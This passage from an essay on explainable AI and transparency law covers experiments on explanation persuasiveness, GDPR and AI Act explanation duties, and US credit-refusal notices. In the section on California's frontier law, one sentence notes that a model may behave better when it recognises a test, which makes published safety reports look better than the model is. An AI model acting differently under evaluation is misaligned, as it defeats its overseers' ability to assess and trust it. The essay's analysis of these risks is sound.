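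When explanations came without sources, people found those for wrong answers about as convincing as those for right answers, rating their justification at 5.51 and 5.52 out of 7. People were less likely to accept a wrong answer if its explanation contradicted itself than if the explanation was consistent or missing. For example, one response claimed that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which put the share at about half. Only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so readers cannot count on finding one.

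In medicine, *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports a similar mixture of benefit and harm. The two can easily occur together. Suppose doctors working alone are right in 75 cases out of 100. With a model's advice, they correct 20 of their 25 mistakes but abandon five diagnoses that were right. They now get 90 cases right, but five patients are misdiagnosed who would have been diagnosed correctly without the advice. An explanation that helped the doctors recognise those five cases would raise the total to 95, but one that only made the advice more persuasive would not help those patients.

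### Empty reasons and larger requests

Organisations may also give explanations just to keep people comfortable. Weller worried that an empty explanation might be enough to do this, but the figures he cited from the photocopier experiment cover only half of its conditions.

In *The Mindlessness of Ostensibly Thoughtful Action*, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz (1978) tested 120 people using a copier at a university library in New York. Just before each person paid to start copying, an experimenter asked to go first to copy either 5 or 20 pages. The request counted as small if the experimenter had fewer pages than the other person, and large if more. The experimenter gave either no reason, the empty reason "because I have to make copies" or the real reason "because I'm in a rush".

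| Request | No reason | Empty reason | Real reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 60% of 15 people | 93% of 15 | 94% of 16 |
| Large | 24% of 25 | 24% of 25 | 42% of 24 |

When the request was large, an empty reason worked no better than no reason. Langer and colleagues concluded that people respond to the familiar form of a request when little is at stake, and pay attention to its content when agreeing would inconvenience them. If so, an empty explanation might satisfy someone who wants to know why a website recommended a film, but would be less likely to satisfy someone who was denied a loan.

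The experiment is too small to settle the matter. With small requests, 14 of 15 people agreed when given an empty reason, and 9 of 15 when given none. *mindlessness in the interpretation of a study on mindlessness* (2024), a post on a statistics blog, puts the standard error of this 33-percentage-point gap at 14 points. The contrast between small and large requests is also 33 points, with a standard error of 19, so chance could plausibly account for it. One of the two experimenters also knew what the study was meant to show.

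Folkes's partial replication, *Mindlessness or mindfulness* (1984), found that people at copying machines did attend to the reason they were given. They agreed less often when the experimenter's reason was not wanting to wait than when it was feeling sick. Two of the studies failed to reproduce the original result, though their conditions and wording were not exactly the same. Langer and colleagues replied that people are sometimes mindful and sometimes not, a much weaker claim than the one that made the experiment famous.

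Kim and colleagues provide better evidence that explanations can reassure people when the model is wrong. When the model gave a wrong answer without an explanation, people said they would probably ask a follow-up question 65.3 percent of the time. When it included an explanation, that fell to 27.6 percent, and people were more confident in their own final answers.

These explanations had plenty of content, so they are closer than the photocopier example to what a lender might send. The letter that gives the applicant's two late payments as the reason also has content, and she cannot tell that it is misleading just by reading it carefully.

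### How much to tell people, and in what order

A fuller explanation would let the applicant check the letter, but she might not be able to follow it. State and colleagues studied this problem with specialists in European data protection law. They contacted about 30, and nine completed a questionnaire. They also held six interviews of about half an hour each. The specialists acted as a bank's legal adviser and judged explanations for customers the bank had refused. The explanations included SHAP charts, counterfactuals and short rules, all produced from a model that combined many decision trees.

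The specialists found the explanations both hard to understand and incomplete. They wanted to know about the training data and how much each fact had counted, but several doubted that an ordinary customer could follow even the explanations as they stood. One called a rule "too difficult for a random bank consumer". The specialists preferred explanations of the individual decision to a chart of the whole model, though some wanted both. Many asked for plain text alongside the charts. State and colleagues describe a trade-off between how much information an explanation contains and how easy it is to understand.

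One way to ease the trade-off is layered disclosure, in which people see a short explanation first and can ask for more. One interviewee argued strongly for this, but the study did not test it. The study collected a few lawyers' opinions about what customers would understand, without asking customers or measuring anyone's decisions.

For *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), Springer and Whittaker built a program that estimated how positive or negative a piece of writing was. One version showed only an overall score, while the other also coloured each word to show its effect on the score. In the first study, all 100 participants used both versions. They expected the more detailed one to perform better but changed their minds after using it, perhaps because the coloured words distracted them and upset their simple ideas about how the program worked. A second study suggested that users might benefit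 from simpler feedback at first.

Springer and Whittaker see an advantage in simple feedback that can hide possible errors while people are learning to use a system. That may be reasonable for a program about moods, because users already know how they feel, but a loan applicant most needs to see the errors in the decision.

For her, the first layer could read, "You scored 33 and needed 50. We used an income of $60,000, a debt ratio of 35 percent and two late payments." The second could explain that she would have qualified with an income of $94,000 or a debt ratio of 6 percent. The third could give the formula. The recorded facts belong in the first layer because she needs them to spot mistakes and may never open the others. In a study by Kim and colleagues, people who were offered links to sources clicked on one only 22 to 28 percent of the time.

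Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues make similar suggestions for people who use a model to make decisions. A loan officer could record her own view of an application before seeing the score, get a warning if the facts are unusual, and see the weights only if she asks for them. The third and fourth experiments give some support to the first two ideas but did not test showing the weights only on request.

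### What experts can do with more detail

Defenders of readable models can reply that an auditor is in a very different position from someone estimating apartment prices online. Seeing the model's weights distracted participants in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' study from a mistake, but the researchers knew from reading those same weights that the model would misprice an apartment with three bathrooms and one bedroom. They note that such a case would have been harder to find with a black box.

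Other evidence supports the same conclusion. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) cites work by Kulesza and colleagues in which people were better at debugging a model when they had an accurate idea of how it worked. The doctors also needed to see the asthma rule to recognise that it was dangerous. An auditor can spend days searching for cases where a model fails, while the people in Kim and colleagues' experiment spent about a minute on each question.

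Even people with technical training can trust detailed explanations too much. For *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur, Nori and colleagues observed 11 data scientists using two tools to look for common problems in a model, and surveyed another 197. One tool displays the curves of an additive model, and the other calculates SHAP values. According to a summary by Jude (2020), the results indicate that data scientists tend to trust these tools too much. The additive model's curves describe its calculations exactly, so unfaithful explanations cannot be the only reason for this excessive trust. The lawyers in State and colleagues' study, who were experts in the rules but not in the charts, also struggled.

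To test fairly whether auditors benefit from more detail, researchers could plant errors in several models, such as a reversed weight or a feature that stands in for race, and give the models to two groups of qualified auditors. One group could run the models on any inputs it liked, and the other could also read their internals. Comparing the errors each group found and the false alarms each raised would show how much the extra detail helped.

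## What the law asks for and whether it can be delivered

In the European Union, an applicant who is refused a loan can demand an explanation if a computer alone made the decision. In the United States, the applicant can demand the main reasons for the refusal. Other laws require companies to document their AI systems for customers, regulators or the public. These laws rely on different ideas of transparency, and existing methods satisfy some of their requirements much better than others.

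### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people. A lender may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract, a specific law authorises it or the applicant has explicitly consented. Where the lender relies on a contract or consent, the applicant can give her view, contest the decision and ask for a person to intervene. Article 15 also entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

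Lawyers disagreed for years about whether the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation. Its preamble mentions such a right, but the binding articles do not use the word "explanation". In 2017 Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued that people could demand only a general account of how a system worked. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles replied that the "meaningful information" the GDPR requires had to help people use their rights, including the right to contest a decision. State and colleagues report that France and Hungary wrote an explicit right to an explanation into national law.

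The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) largely settled the question. A mobile phone company had refused a woman, known as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet's automated assessment had rated her a poor risk. The agency told her that it had given certain social and demographic facts equal weight. It also sent her a score that implied very good credit, which was inconsistent with the refusal. An expert appointed by a Viennese court thought she needed the formula, her own value for each factor and the ranges within which different people got the same value. The expert thought she also needed a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

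The Court held that CK had a genuine right to an explanation of both how the mechanism worked and the result it gave for her. The agency had to describe the procedure and principles "actually applied", briefly and clearly enough for her to understand which of her data it had used. A complex formula or a detailed account of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A system's complexity does not excuse its owner from explaining it. The Court did not adopt the expert's list, but suggested that the Viennese court could find it sufficient for the agency to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result.

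Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed trade secrecy. The Court decided that a company making this claim must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the scores on the expert's list. Austrian law normally denied access that would compromise a business secret, and the Court found this rule incompatible with the GDPR. The result is close to the staged disclosure that *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* recommends.

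"Actually applied" means the explanation must be faithful, and "concise" means it must be brief. It can be both here because the Court did not ask for a complete account of the model. The lender could tell the refused applicant which three facts it used, which way each one counts, and that she would have qualified with an income of $94,000 or a debt ratio of 6 percent. It could also send the formula, which is simple, with three weights and a constant, but it would still need to give the explanation in plain words.

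A lender with a neural network could find and check similar figures by running the network on changed facts. This would probably satisfy the Court's suggestion about credit profiles. It fits less well with the duty to describe a procedure, because countless models would approve her at $94,000 and refuse her at $93,000. A lender that relies only on counterfactuals therefore takes some legal risk. The specialists whom State and colleagues consulted gave mixed verdicts on the charts and counterfactuals they saw, and the researchers could not conclude that any one method complied with the GDPR.

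### Explanations and instructions under the AI Act

The GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not cover a loan refusal if an officer considers the score and then genuinely decides. Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* partly fills this gap by covering decisions that an organisation bases on a high-risk system's output, even if a person makes the final choice. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect can ask for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The Act lists assessing people's creditworthiness as a high-risk use. It would clearly cover the lender's neural network, but the three-feature scorecard might not meet its definition of an AI system.

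Article 86 requires the lender to give reasons for a decision and to explain what part the software and the staff each played in it. If the loan officer refuses everyone who scores below 50, an explanation of the score covers nearly the whole decision. If she approves some of them after an interview, the lender must also explain how she judged this particular applicant, which no method for explaining models can do.

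Under Article 13, companies that develop high-risk systems ("providers") must make them transparent enough for the companies that use them ("deployers") to interpret the output and use it properly. Providers must also supply instructions covering the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks and, where appropriate, performance for particular groups. Most of these requirements concern disclosing information. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an online guide for deployers, notes that the provider does not answer applicants, so a lender that buys its model depends on these instructions when it writes an explanation.

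Caraker and colleagues argue that providers should warn deployers when retraining can reorder the features in an explanation. They treat this as one of the "known and foreseeable circumstances" that Article 13 requires providers to disclose. Their reading is open to doubt because the provision they cite covers circumstances that affect accuracy, robustness or cybersecurity, and two equally accurate models can rank features differently. The warning would still be useful to a lender that copies feature rankings into its letters.

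In June 2026 the European Parliament and the Council postponed much of this by adopting an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to the text on EUR-Lex, the main rules for listed high-risk uses, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI built into regulated products apply from 2 August 2028. One reason for the delay was a shortage of technical standards. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by then.

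Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the amended list of dates in Holistic AI's *Article 113* makes no exception for its chapter. But it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027, so a lender could argue that it owes nobody an explanation under Article 86 before then. Even afterwards, the Act will cover a private lender's existing high-risk system only if the system's design changes significantly, so a lender that leaves the design alone could stay outside the Act for years.

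### The reasons an American lender must give

American law has required reasons for credit refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It cannot simply say that her score was too low. The official commentary on Regulation B says that the reasons must be factors the lender actually scored, and that listing more than four is unlikely to help the applicant. The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against her.

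The commentary also describes two acceptable ways to find the main reasons. A lender can look for the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants, or below the average for people who scored at or just above the cut-off. Suppose people in this second group average 80 thousand dollars in income, a 35 percent debt ratio and one late payment, which gives a score of 51. The table shows both methods applied to the refused applicant.

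| | Income | Debt ratio | Late payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her points | 30 | −21 | −16 |
| Average for all applicants | 35 | −18 | −8 |
| Her shortfall | 5 | 3 | 8 |
| Average just above the cut-off | 40 | −21 | −8 |
| Her shortfall | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Her late payments are the main reason under the first method, and her income is the main reason under the second. The first method reproduces her Shapley values, apart from the sign, so the choice of comparison group affects legal notices as well as software. The lender still makes that choice even when the model is fully readable.

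A notice that lists late payments first would be lawful, even though she would still have been one point short with a clean record. Under the American duty, she learns what counted most against her. Under the European Court's suggestion, she would learn what would have changed the result, which an applicant needs more if she wants to try again.

The federal regulator, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), published two circulars on how these rules apply to complex models. The 2022 circular, as quoted by the law firm Krieg DeVault, said that lenders could not excuse a breach by claiming their technology was too opaque to understand. The second warned lenders against ticking the nearest reason on a sample form when the real one was more specific. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that the bureau withdrew both on 12 May 2025. The duty remains, because the circulars interpreted the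 law and did not create it. But lenders no longer have official guidance on how the duty applies to neural networks, and they may also expect less enforcement.

### When retraining would change the reason

Caraker and colleagues point out that retraining a model can change which reason a notice gives first. In their credit example, SHAP can rank income first in about half of 20 training runs and debt-to-income ratio first in the other half.

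This does not make the notice false, because the lender has to state the reasons for its own decision, which it made with one particular model. Model A adds 7 points for each step up in income and 5 for each step down in debt, while model B adds 5 for income and 7 for debt. If model A refused an applicant who is one step worse than average on both, a notice that puts income first is accurate, whatever model B would have done.

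The notice would be wrong if the lender refused her with model A, replaced it with model B the following week and then used model B to work out the reasons. An average over many retrained models has the same fault. To comply, the lender should calculate the reasons when it makes the decision, or keep a copy of every model it has used.

It can also make the notice less sensitive to retraining by listing both income and debt, since the rules allow several reasons. The list is then the same for both models and only the order differs. This works less well with forty correlated features, where retraining could push a feature out of the top four.

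Like a counterfactual, a notice can go out of date when the lender retrains its model. If the applicant is 6 points short and raises her income by one step because the notice listed income first, model A would approve her but model B would not. American law does not require the lender to warn her of this.

### Laws that ask only for disclosure

Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, to prepare technical documentation for regulators, give information to companies that build on the models, and publish a summary of the training content. Developers can meet these duties without being able to explain any of a model's outputs. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* confirms that the duties have applied since 2 August 2025. Developers of models released before that date have until 2 August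 2027 to comply.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, is a purer case. It requires the largest developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, such as a model helping to cause more than 50 deaths in one incident. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Developers may redact trade secrets but must explain why, and they may not make materially false statements about these risks.

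Developers can deliver all of this today. How much the public learns depends on the tests behind the reports. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, its developer can publish an honest report that makes the model look safer than it is.

### Matching the duties to the methods

| Duty | Applies in December 2026? | Readable model | Post-hoc explanation | Disclosure alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
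| GDPR, Article 15 | Yes | Enough, if the lender explains it in plain words | A checked counterfactual may be enough | Not enough |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Formally, but a lender could dispute it | Enough, with an account of what staff did | May be enough if checked against the model | Not enough |
| AI Act, Article 13 | No | Helps, but deployers still need the documents | Can help deployers interpret outputs | Covers most of it |
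| AI Act, Article 53 | Yes | Not required | Not required | Enough |
| US credit notices | Yes | Enough | Enough only if the reasons match the model | Not enough |
| California's frontier law | Yes | Not required | Not required | Enough |

The duties to give individual reasons are much harder to meet if the lender has a language model read each applicant's whole file. The lender can delete the late payments, run the model again and see whether the answer changes. But to call them a principal reason, the lender also has to know that nothing else in the file mattered more. The file may contain hundreds of facts and remarks, including a branch manager's note that the model's written reasoning might leave out. No current method reliably meets the American duty here. A safer design would use the language model only to extract income, debts and late payments from the file, and leave the decision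 to a scorecard.

### Should the law require readable models?

None of these laws requires a readable model. Rudin complained in 2018 that European law asked for an explanation without making clear whether it had to be accurate, complete or faithful. The Court of Justice of the European Union has since answered part of this complaint by requiring an explanation of the procedure actually applied, but somebody still has to check that the explanation matches the procedure. In CK's case, for example, the agency's account of equal weights did not match her refusal. An official can check a scorecard by hand, but checking a neural network requires access, software and someone who knows how to use them.

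People who would accept post-hoc explanations can cite Wachter and colleagues' argument for counterfactuals. They can also argue that a ban on opaque models would hurt some of the people it was meant to protect. If the best readable model is one percentage point less accurate, a lender with 100,000 applicants makes 1,000 more mistakes. The loss of accuracy would be far greater for medical images or text than for credit data. Legislators would also have to decide whether "readable" covers an additive model with dozens of curves.

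The CFPB offered a compromise in a footnote to its 2022 circular, which has since been withdrawn. It accepted that lenders might use post-hoc methods but said they had to be able to validate the results, which might not be possible for less interpretable models. A lender could then choose an opaque model, but it would have to prove that its explanations were faithful, rather than leaving applicants to prove that they weren't.

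For a model with few inputs, the proof can be simple. The lender can treat the scorecard with the added penalty for strain, which gives the refused applicant 31 points, as a black box. It replaces one of her facts at a time with the average for all applicants and runs the model again. Her score rises by 8 points with average late payments, by 7 with average income and by 5 with an average debt ratio. These results support a notice that lists the reasons in that order, and the lender can file them with a copy of the model in case she challenges the notice. A lender whose model is too complicated for any such check would have to choose a different model.
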